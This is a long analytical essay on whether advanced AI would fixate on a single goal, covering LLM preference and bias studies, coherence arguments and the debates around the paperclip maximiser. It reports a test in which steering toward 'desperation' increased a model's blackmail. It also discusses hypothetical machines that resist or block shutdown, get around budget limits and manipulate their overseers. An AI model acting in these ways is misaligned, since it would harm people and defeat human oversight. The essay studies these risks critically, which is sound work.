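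Steering is an artificial intervention, so it shows that a state can cause a kind of behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The researchers also compared six versions of the blackmail test without steering, and blackmail was more common in versions that made "desperate" more active. That is weaker evidence, because a more threatening message could independently increase both blackmail and the activity of "desperate". These results come from one company's study of one of its own models. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the study doesn't show that the model feels anything, and Luo Lab, at Stanford University, considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us about biological brains.

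### Whether models choose more consistently than people

A model with human-like emotions could still choose more consistently than a person, and some earlier studies suggested that models do. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which GPT scored higher on rationality than people in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. In a 2025 experiment, markets of language models kept prices closer to the assets' value than human markets did. Both results are evidence of fewer reasoning errors, but they don't show whether the models had drives.

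*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function. It found that more capable models appeared to have more coherent values. This finding supports the third premise, that such an agent will pursue its goals more consistently, at least for what models say they prefer. It doesn't support the fifth, because a coherent utility function can cover any number of things. It also doesn't show whether the values were copied from human writing, produced by post-training, or both.

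Models did less well in more recent tests. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Every model reliably preferred an investment that was better in both respects. Transitivity scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four of the models, so models rarely preferred A to B and B to C but C to A.

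The models were much worse at ignoring things that shouldn't matter. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same investment twice, as option A and option B, a model should have been indifferent. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment of the two, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. To calculate the other scores, the researchers asked each question in both orders and removed the effect of position. The corrected preference for one investment over another is

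½ × (preference for A over B − preference for A over B after swapping the labels)

where each preference is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses A. Suppose the first number is 3 and the second is 1. The corrected preference is 1 in favour of the investment that was originally A. But a user who asks only once will see the model choose that investment about 95 per cent of the time if it is listed as A, and only about 27 per cent of the time if it is listed as B. So a model can have a perfect score for transitivity and still give a customer different advice depending on the order of the list. Buchanan and Foster point out that this matters only when a model is close to indifferent, as the model in this example is.

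Adding a third option that was clearly worse also changed the odds between the other two. If a model picks A twice as often as B, it should still do so when a poor option C is added. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. Scores for the condition on irrelevant alternatives ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Both failures look like errors in how models process a list rather than drives, since a model is unlikely to have a drive to choose the letter A.

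All 12 models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster estimated the degree with the formula V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where V is the value of an investment to the model, μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more risk aversion. For example, a safer investment might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a riskier one a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20. For Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of about 0.003, the safer one is worth about 4.6 and the riskier one about 6.6, so it would choose the riskier one. For Ministral 3, with a β of about 0.011, they are worth about 3.6 and 2.9, so it would choose the safer one.

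This caution could be copied from human writing, because much of what people write about money advises care. The preference is consistent, but it doesn't seem hard to change. When the researchers trained one model further to have a particular attitude to risk, its choices closely matched the target. A developer can therefore give a model something close to a chosen utility function, at least for simple choices between investments. This slightly supports the old picture of an AI whose designer sets its goal.

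### Human errors, larger and sometimes reversed

Some tests of language models repeat experiments on people almost exactly. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used four problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, each with a safe option and a gamble. They described every problem both by what would be saved and by what would be lost. In some runs, the model could read up to four of seven cards of extra information before choosing. The table shows how often each model took the safe option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings with and without cards.

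| Model | Safe choices when described as gains, no cards (%) | Safe choices when described as losses, no cards (%) | Gap, no cards (points) | Gap, up to four cards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |

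Without cards, every model made the human error, and four of the six showed a larger gap than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the problems to 198 students. Among decisions made after reading at most one card, the gap was 19 points. This isn't a clean comparison, because the students saw different problems in the two wordings and always saw the gains first.

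The smaller gaps with cards are hard to interpret because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time when it was described in terms of gains, so the cards could only make them choose it more often under the other wording, which would narrow the gap. A model could therefore look less sensitive to wording just because the cards had steered it away from the gamble.

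The natural explanation for the gaps without cards is that these models copied a human pattern, since they learned from human writing and err in the same direction as people. The disease problem is famous, so it may also have been in their training data. But it would be odd to call this pattern a drive, since, as with the shopper and the calculator, we don't need hunger or fear to explain it.

All six models answered without first writing out their reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which this kind of wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That would suggest that a model can overcome the error by reasoning first, and would support the rationality claim for models that do so.

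*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no such benefit. Kraishan gave seven models 30 business decisions that tested six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and in one with an irrelevant feature, such as a misleading number. The bias score was the change in the model's average answer divided by the length of the scale. For instance, if a misleading high number moved the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score was 2/10 = 0.2. The score was positive if the answer moved in the direction human answers do, and negative if it moved the other way.

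The reasoning models' bias scores, compared by size regardless of direction, were on average 0.031 higher than those of comparable models that answered directly, a difference that could be due to chance. More thinking didn't reliably reduce bias. However, the amount of thinking varied less than Kraishan had requested. GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly a paragraph, at every setting above zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a model would do if it thought for an hour.

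More surprisingly, only anchoring on a misleading number clearly shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing reliably shifted them the opposite way, and three other biases leaned that way in all seven models. The models therefore don't seem to be simply copying people. They may have learned about the biases from textbooks and overcorrected, but Kraishan's experiment can't show whether they did. It does show a reasoning error, because an irrelevant feature changed the answer.

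Chandramouli and Gernand found framing effects in the human direction and Kraishan found the reverse, most likely because their questions or models differed. Kraishan used only five framing questions, which asked for an answer on a scale instead of a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Lack of reasoning can't explain the opposite results, because three of Kraishan's models didn't reason either. If a model's bias can change direction from one kind of question to another, then showing a human weakness on a famous problem doesn't mean the model has that weakness in general.

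Instructions can reduce a model's biases, but not dependably. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report that asking models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. In Kraishan's experiment, telling a model to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five relevant questions, though with so few questions this could be chance. But *CogBias* (2026) found that instructions meant to remove bias raised accuracy on framing questions from 17.7 to 24.3 per cent but lowered it on discounting questions from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent, averaged over three models. Like a person who drops a habit of mind everywhere, the models may have dropped it where it was useful, or they may have misunderstood the instruction.

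A model might recommend a bad investment because it overestimates the return, or because it estimates the return correctly but favours risk. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers a method to help distinguish these problems by comparing what a model believes with the utility function that best explains its choices. The method describes only behaviour, so it can't identify the internal mechanism that causes either problem.

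These tests also treat a model as a single chooser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory was about one agent choosing within explicit budgets, so researchers who apply it to a language model have to treat a prompt as something like a budget. If Amodei is right about personas, changing the wording might also change which character answers. A cautious accountant and a keen gambler could each have consistent preferences, but if they took turns answering, their combined answers would look irrational.

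## The machine with a single goal, and the objections to it

Today's language models take on borrowed characters and have changeable biases, so they look very little like a machine with a single goal. People imagined such a machine long before language models existed, usually as a servant that follows an order too literally.

The idea is as old as the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives an example involving AI from 1947, Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". Its robots exist to keep people from harm, so they forbid people to do almost anything.

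In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener turned the idea into a technical warning in *Science*. He argued that machines can act much faster than people, so someone who gives a machine the wrong purpose may notice only when it is too late to step in. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. He imagined a computer that learns to fight by playing war games. If the scoring rules don't match the country's interests, the computer may sacrifice the country to win on points.

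Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine with the innocent-sounding goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The machine might use up the Earth to build computers for the search. Finding a proof would complete the task, but nobody knows how much computing that would take.

The paperclip maximiser has no such end. In Bostrom's 2003 version, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In his 2014 book, the AI begins as the manager of a single factory. According to *paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky says the original lesson was that the builders give the machine some other goal and it ends up with one they never chose. Most readers instead conclude that the danger is a foolish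 order. A company can easily avoid ordering a machine to make endless paperclips, but it is much harder to be sure that training hasn't produced an equally odd goal by accident.

### Four tests for fixation

A monomaniacal AI has to meet four tests:

- Its final goal is narrow, so only one kind of result matters to it.
- The goal lasts, so the machine has it in the factory, in a conversation and after its makers have gone home.
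- Nothing satisfies the goal, because there is always more to do for it.
- The goal overrides every other consideration that conflicts with it.

These tests describe how a machine behaves, so it can meet them without feeling obsessed, just as a solid-fuel rocket burns until its fuel runs out without feeling anything.

| | Narrow | Lasts across situations | Never satisfied | Overrides everything else |
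|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI agent repairing a database for three days | Yes, during the job | No | No | Not if it accepts other limits |
| Person who washes her hands compulsively | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chess program only plays chess because it can do nothing else, and it has no plans for the time between games. The agent repairing the database is persistent, but if it works properly, it will stop when the database is fixed or when its owner cancels the job. The woman who washes her hands is the most like the paperclip maximiser, but she also wants to get to work on time and, unlike the maximiser, wishes she could stop, so she may see a doctor.

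A machine could also be dangerous without meeting all four tests. Minsky's computer would stop once it had its proof, but it might already have used up the Earth by then.

### The shape of the utility function

The tests are about what a machine values, and its rationality doesn't determine that, as the example of the machine that played chess and checkers showed. A similar machine might have 100 units of steel to divide between two products, with a units going to one and b to the other. If it values the result at √a + √b, an even split is worth about 14.1 and putting everything into one product is worth only 10, so it splits the steel.

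Suppose a machine can make a total of 100 units of two products, and it values the result at a + 0.9b, where a and b are the amounts of each. An even split is worth 95 and making only the first product is worth 100, so the machine makes none of the second, even though it values a unit of it almost as highly.

That 10 per cent difference in value doesn't produce fixation by itself. With the formula √a + 0.9√b, the machine would put about 55 units into the first product and 45 into the second. Under the square-root formulas, each extra unit of a product is worth less than the one before, so the machine soon does better by switching to the other. Under a + 0.9b, an extra unit of the first product is always worth 1 and an extra unit of the second always 0.9, so the machine never has a reason to switch.

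The shape also affects how much risk a machine will take. Suppose a machine has only one product and can either keep its 100 units of steel or try to seize 10,000. The attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and failure leaves the machine with nothing. If value rises in proportion to steel, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, compared with 100 for keeping the steel, so the machine tries. If value is the square root of the amount of steel, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 10, so it doesn't. *Superintelligence 12* mentions risk-averse preferences like the second as one way to make a machine less inclined to make ambitious investments.

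All these machines satisfy the axioms of rational choice, but they also all prefer more steel to less, including the one that divides it evenly among its products. That machine doesn't fixate on one product, but no amount of steel is enough for it, and a person who needs the same steel might not care how many products it makes.

### A machine that wants only ten paperclips

Bostrom argues that even a limited goal, the obvious remedy, can keep a machine busy forever. The fourth premise was that an agent with one goal and no competing drive has no internal reason to stop. An agent that wants to boil one kettle was a difficulty for that premise, because it seemed to have every reason to stop afterwards. Bostrom's 2012 example of a limited goal was a machine that wants 32 paperclips. A blogger's 2020 summary of his later book, *Superintelligence*, gives the number as a million, and the reading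 group used ten.

Suppose the machine scores 1 for having ten good paperclips and 0 for anything else. It has made ten and estimates a 99.9 per cent chance that they are all good. A check would find and repair 90 per cent of faults, raising the chance to 99.99 per cent. The check therefore adds 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009 to the expected score. Doing nothing adds 0, so the machine checks. The next check adds 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009. The gain never reaches zero, so the machine never has a reason to stop, and it may seek better instruments and more electricity for the checks.

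All the checks the machine could ever make are worth only 0.001 together, so if each one also loses it a fixed amount, however small, it will eventually stop. If each check loses it 0.00005, for example, the first two are worth making and the third isn't. Bostrom allows for this, since he says the machine will keep checking only if this has no relevant downside and no alternative has a higher expected utility.

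But the cost has to count in the machine's own utility function. Electricity costs the factory's owner money, and a machine whose utility function counts only paperclips has no reason to save it. If the owner cuts off its budget, the machine has a reason to get around the limit, much as the coffee robot had a reason to disable its switch.

A second goal would also end the checking, though not always helpfully. Suppose the machine also values staples at 0.0001 each, without limit, and making one takes as much effort as a check. After the first check, a second check is worth only 0.00009, so the machine switches to making staples and never stops.

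Giving the goal a deadline works better. If the goal is to have ten sound paperclips at midnight, nothing the machine does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded, but it might still take extreme measures before then.

Another idea is to ask the machine for a 99.9 per cent probability of success instead of success itself, so that it can stop when it gets there. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the machine could never be certain that it had reached 99.9 per cent, so it would start checking that instead. Whether it would keep checking seems to depend on the design. A program can halt when a stored number passes 0.999 without having any further goal of being right about the number. But if its goal is to make that number high, it could overwrite the number.

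Limiting the goal to one place doesn't necessarily help either. Bostrom points out that a machine whose goal concerned only its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to calculate better plans for that planet or to defend it.

One reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed a simpler instruction: make ten paperclips, then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The reader argued that a machine that couldn't understand the second half couldn't understand "ten paperclips" either. That is a good reply to the worry that the machine would misunderstand. But the builders have to make the second half part of its goal, which is harder than making it understand the words. They would also have to decide how much disturbance was acceptable, since every action disturbs the world a little.

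So the fourth premise is true of some modest goals, but only when the machine's own standard includes no penalty for effort. That assumption is unusual for a useful machine, though it is easy to make by accident, because someone who writes down what she wants may not think to list everything she would be sorry to lose.

### Why a clever machine might keep a silly goal

All these machines are brilliant at reaching goals that most people would consider pointless. The orthogonality thesis implies that such machines are possible, and Bostrom's main reason for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, the same route planner can find the shortest road to the coast or the one with the most petrol stations, and a better search method helps with either task.

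Bostrom acknowledges exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Even if some beliefs can motivate, a machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from a human that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

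These arguments are about what is possible. Critics of the paperclip maximiser usually claim either that it is impossible or that anything intelligent enough to be dangerous would be very unlikely to have such a goal.

### Whether the scenario contradicts itself

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that it isn't possible, at least for machines whose makers tried to make them friendly. His title refers to a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and decides to connect everyone to a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. If a person seriously suggested this, he says, most of us would question her sanity, so it is odd to call the machine superintelligent. He quotes a similar complaint from Bill Hibbard about Yudkowsky's example of a machine that learns to value smiling faces and covers the galaxy in microscopic pictures of them. Hibbard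 objects that a machine clever enough to control a galaxy would be able to tell a tiny drawing from a face.

The usual reply, which *Superintelligence 12* gives, is that the machine knows what its makers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. In the same way, a tax lawyer may understand exactly what parliament intended and still use a loophole.

Loosemore's deeper argument is that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities are sometimes wrong and its calculations often stop early. Yet in the dopamine scenario, the machine carries on with its plan even after its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of a design error. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks no coherent system could know that it makes mistakes and also treat its own conclusions as beyond question. In his view, a machine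 built that way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account, which would make it safe.

This confuses a conclusion with a goal. A machine that doubts its own reasoning should ask whether the drip will really produce pleasure. It has no similar reason to ask whether pleasure is the right goal, because it didn't reach that goal by reasoning. It can even agree with the programmers that they made a mistake. The machine with ten paperclips keeps checking because it can never rule out having made an error, so it doesn't think itself infallible.

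Loosemore's argument is more persuasive about machines that are supposed to consult people. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so they approved of its plans. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his essay, Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't first check whether they approved of the rewiring. He says Yudkowsky has assumed that efficiency outranks every other instruction, when a designer could easily rank it lower.

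That seems right, since a machine that must get permission before doing anything drastic can't begin with the rewiring. But Yudkowsky also warned that programmers can make mistakes in the checking code. The code might accept a "yes" from someone the machine had misled, for example, or fail to count a series of small changes as drastic. So the scenario is coherent, and whether it would happen depends on how well the programmers wrote the rule.

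Loosemore also blamed a particular design, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and calculates a utility for each possible state of the world. He preferred systems in which many simple parts adjust to one another and no single rule decides the outcome. In 2014 he argued that no machine of the first design had reached human-level intelligence, whereas human minds are working examples of the second. Modern neural networks are closer to the design he preferred, and language models don't contain a written utility function. This makes it less likely that one badly written line will produce a paperclip maximiser. It doesn't rule out fixation, because people can gamble compulsively even though their brains have the kind of design Loosemore preferred.

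### Whether complex minds have complex motives

In a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He thought a real paperclip maximiser would more likely write poems about paperclips than destroy the universe.

Humans fit this pattern, but their motives come from an evolutionary history that a standalone AI doesn't share. We therefore can't tell from people alone whether complex motives are necessary for intelligence or merely developed alongside it. A paperclip maximiser's behaviour would also be complex, but all of it could serve one final goal. It would have to run mines, negotiate with suppliers and predict elections, and it might well write poems if they helped to sell paperclips. Cegłowski's claim is more plausible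 as a prediction about machines that learn from human writing, since they seem to pick up many human motives at once.

*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that the best possible paperclip maximiser could not question its goal, because doing so might change the goal and lead to fewer paperclips. It would therefore lack doubt, self-reflection and any sense of the big picture. The post concludes that it would be a collection of specialised programs. In the discussion, its author adds that an army of such machines would generally lose to an army with real general intelligence.

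A reader replied that most people call a machine generally intelligent if it can solve many kinds of problems in many environments, and that an AI built to win a war presumably wouldn't need to question the war. Another asked whether the trouble with psychopaths is really that they aren't clever enough to know that other people dislike pain. These replies seem enough to reject the claim that an intelligent machine with a single goal is impossible.

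The post does identify a possible weakness. Forbidding a machine to think about one subject could leave a blind spot with unpredictable effects elsewhere. But the builders may not need to forbid anything. A machine could think freely about its goal and still keep it, if it judged every alternative goal by the number of paperclips that would result.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* gave a more practical reason to expect several goals. Even an investor who cares about only risk and return finds it hard to combine them into one number, so a sensibly designed mind wouldn't try to combine everything it cared about. Someone else replied that a designer who writes a mind from scratch could give it one utility function. The investor's difficulty counts in favour of the paperclip maximiser, because a machine that values only one thing has nothing to combine.

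### Whether general intelligence includes ethics

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful objection in 2021. They state the argument for danger as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end humanity. Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

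The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which covers virtually everything humans can do with their minds, while the premise about goals concerns only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Humans can reason about ethics, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be better at it than we are. It would presumably recognize that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and change its goal.

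Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear such machines expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a claim is different from coming to believe it. A more intelligent machine can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad is false, and the machine will reject it because it is intelligent. If "bad" means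 "causes suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can accept the claim and keep pursuing its goal, because it has no goal of avoiding either.

Häggström accepts that the machine could reflect on its goal, though he thinks it is unclear how often it would. But it can judge the alternatives only by its present goal, so a paperclip maximiser will nearly always keep that goal, for the reason Omohundro gave.

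Even a perfectly rational machine can have reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine gives up its goal because doing so results in more paperclips. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to trade.

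The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This protects the thesis only by counting any machine that changed its goal for moral reasons as never having had that goal. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

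He also says that for his argument to fail, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to make the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, would give all three together a chance of 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The claims may not be independent, but a person can be fairly confident of each and still doubt that a machine would reform itself.

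Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a machine that followed it might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom considered this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise in which the machine would use nearly all of the accessible universe for pleasure and leave the Milky Way to humans.

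One possibility between these extremes, which Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong, is that a machine revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number of them. Intelligence would then rule out some goals without leading every machine to the same one, and builders would need to know which starting goals lead to good final ones.

Müller and Cannon's distinction shows that "superintelligent" shouldn't be defined to include moral wisdom and then used as if it meant only skill. Häggström's reply works if we use the narrower meaning throughout, because skill at reaching goals is enough to make a machine dangerous. Neither side can settle by definition whether the machines people know how to build would have final goals as stable as the paperclip maximiser's.

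### How a mind with many goals looks from outside

Yudkowsky objects to the word "monomaniacal" for a different reason. He imagines a being that cares only about arranging specks of dust into heaps, each containing a prime number of specks. Humans would look monomaniacal to this being. They pursue love, music, food and many other things, but none of these is a heap of dust, and no argument will persuade them to care about one. He thinks a machine with a hundred strange goals would look monomaniacal to us in the same way, because none of its goals would include people living good lives.

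This explains indifference well, but the four tests require more than indifference. Most people stop eating when they have had enough, they sleep, and they leave most of the world's dust alone. They would have no interest in what the being with the heaps was doing, but the being could often continue undisturbed. A machine whose goals nothing could satisfy, however, would eventually want the dust too.

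The number of goals can also matter. Suppose a machine has a hundred equally important goals, one of which is human welfare, and the value it gets from each is the square root of the resources that goal receives. It would give human welfare 1 per cent of everything it controlled, which could be plenty if it controlled a solar system. If value instead rose in proportion to resources, and another goal were even slightly more important, people would get nothing.

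Yudkowsky thinks the chance that any of the hundred goals would be human welfare is close to zero, and that adding more goals helps about as much as giving a monkey a hundred attempts at writing Shakespeare. He accepts that training on human text makes a good outcome more likely, but he doesn't think it makes one likely enough. The comparison is fair if a machine's goals are close to random. Evidence from language models suggests they aren't, since the models' behaviour reflects recognisably human motives, including kindness and spite. We can't tell from this which of those motives would survive in a much more capable machine, or how much weight it would give them.

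## Whether pressure towards consistency would give an AI one goal

An AI might start with a jumble of motives, as present language models seem to, and still end up with something like a single goal. Some writers expect this because a mind with contradictory preferences wastes resources, and a capable mind would stop doing so. Their arguments are called coherence arguments. If these arguments are sound, the fifth premise, that advanced AI will have one goal and no competing drive, might follow from the AI's capability alone, however its makers built it.

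### From wasted apples to a utility function

Omohundro made an early version of the argument, about machines that can rewrite themselves. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. A self-improving machine that found such circular preferences in itself would have a reason to remove them, because it could use the wasted resources for something it wanted. He therefore expected such machines to become utility maximisers.

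Yudkowsky gave a more general version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. If she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated, which means that another strategy would have been better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Her mistake was treating an orange as worth 4 apples when she bought and only 2 or 3 when she sold.

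The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend 1 million dollars on a liver transplant for one child, 100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people, or 10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that will save about 100. If he pays for the transplant and refuses the other two, he saves one life when 110,000 dollars would have saved about 103. To avoid this, he has to spend as if each life had a consistent price, although he may never think of a number and doesn't care about money for its own sake.

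The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximising of expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add that such an AI would pursue goals in the world, acquire resources and resist being switched off. They would also have to show that the AI had one narrow goal to conclude that it would fixate.

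### A robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that even if advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, this tells us nothing about what it will do, because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. One such function gives the machine a point whenever it does what it would in fact do in that situation, and nothing otherwise. In symbols, U(h, a) = 1 if the machine would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

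One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Each second it moves its left or right arm, following a random list that begins left, right, right. If its utility function gives one point for each twitch that matches the list, the robot scores 3 for its first three twitches, which is the maximum. A robot whose list begins left, left, left also maximises its utility, under a different function. So if all we know about a robot is that it maximises some utility function, we can't predict any of its twitches. Nobody can exploit these robots either, since they don't want anything that a trader could take from them.

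The twitching robot is only a random list and two motors, so it would keep twitching until someone switched it off. A machine that planned by the simple score would resist. Suppose someone reaches for the switch with 1,000 seconds left, and blocking the switch takes one second. The machine would block it, because it would miss the point for one twitch and keep the other 999. The simple score therefore doesn't quite describe the robot. We can fix this by awarding no more points after the first departure from the list. Blocking the switch is then worth 0 and one last twitch is worth 1, so the score fits the robot again, but only because we already knew what the robot would do.

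Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a robot, but this is a fact about what people want from machines and doesn't follow from the theorem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goals.

The argument becomes informative once we know what an agent cares about. If Alice wants only fruit, her trades were a mistake, but if she enjoys trading, they may have been worth 3 apples. Defenders of coherence arguments often say they meant only that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to describe how it pursues them. That is a reasonable use of the theory, but it assumes that the agent has goals instead of proving it.

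*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his logic but argues that he overlooks an important connection between consistency and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A utility function that described a day of the robot's twitching would need 86,400 entries, one for each second. A chess program's utility function can be as short as "win", and it helps predict moves in positions nobody has seen before. Shah expects a machine that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, since such a function would have to be fairly simple. So we would need to know whether the machine uses a simple utility function to plan, and we can't learn this from its consistency alone.

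### Preferences with gaps

Thornley thinks the argument fails earlier, at its first step. He checked the theorems people cite for it and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Some other results do concern sure losses, but they are about an agent's beliefs, or they assume that it can rank all its options. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he says ignored completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options, even if only as equals.

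Thornley calls a failure to rank two options a preferential gap. Like the woman who couldn't rank law and music, a collector may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

Critics say that such a gap can cost her money. She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but she has a gap between the album and each of these. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer them to the album. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too. She has then lost a dollar, even though she knew about both offers in advance.

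But her preferences don't force her to accept both offers. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took the album, and A-minus is worse than A, so under this rule she refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

It can be proved that this rule never forces her to act against her own preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would force her to act against her preferences only if it forbade B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes even less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and kept A in the first place.

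Real agents seldom know every offer in advance. Thornley answers that when an agent loses something through ignorance, its preferences aren't to blame. This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less helpful for predicting what training will do to a machine, because a training process that penalises losses may change the machine's preferences whether or not they caused the loss.

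The rule also makes her choices depend on what she has already turned down. If nobody had offered her A, she might have swapped the album for the plain egg. After turning down A, she refuses that swap, just as she would if she preferred the album. The more options an agent has turned down, the more it may behave as if it had no gaps. So a machine that runs for a long time could keep its gaps and still become harder to distinguish from a utility maximiser.

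Some critics object mainly to Thornley's title. They use "coherence theorem" more loosely than he does, for any result showing that agents who avoid a certain kind of loss must have a certain kind of consistency. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* at the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader calls the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wants a more compelling case against completeness and against other versions of the exploitation argument. The dispute over the term doesn't matter much here. On completeness, Thornley only has to show that an advanced AI could have gaps in its preferences without losing anything, not that it will have them, and given his assumptions, he does show this.

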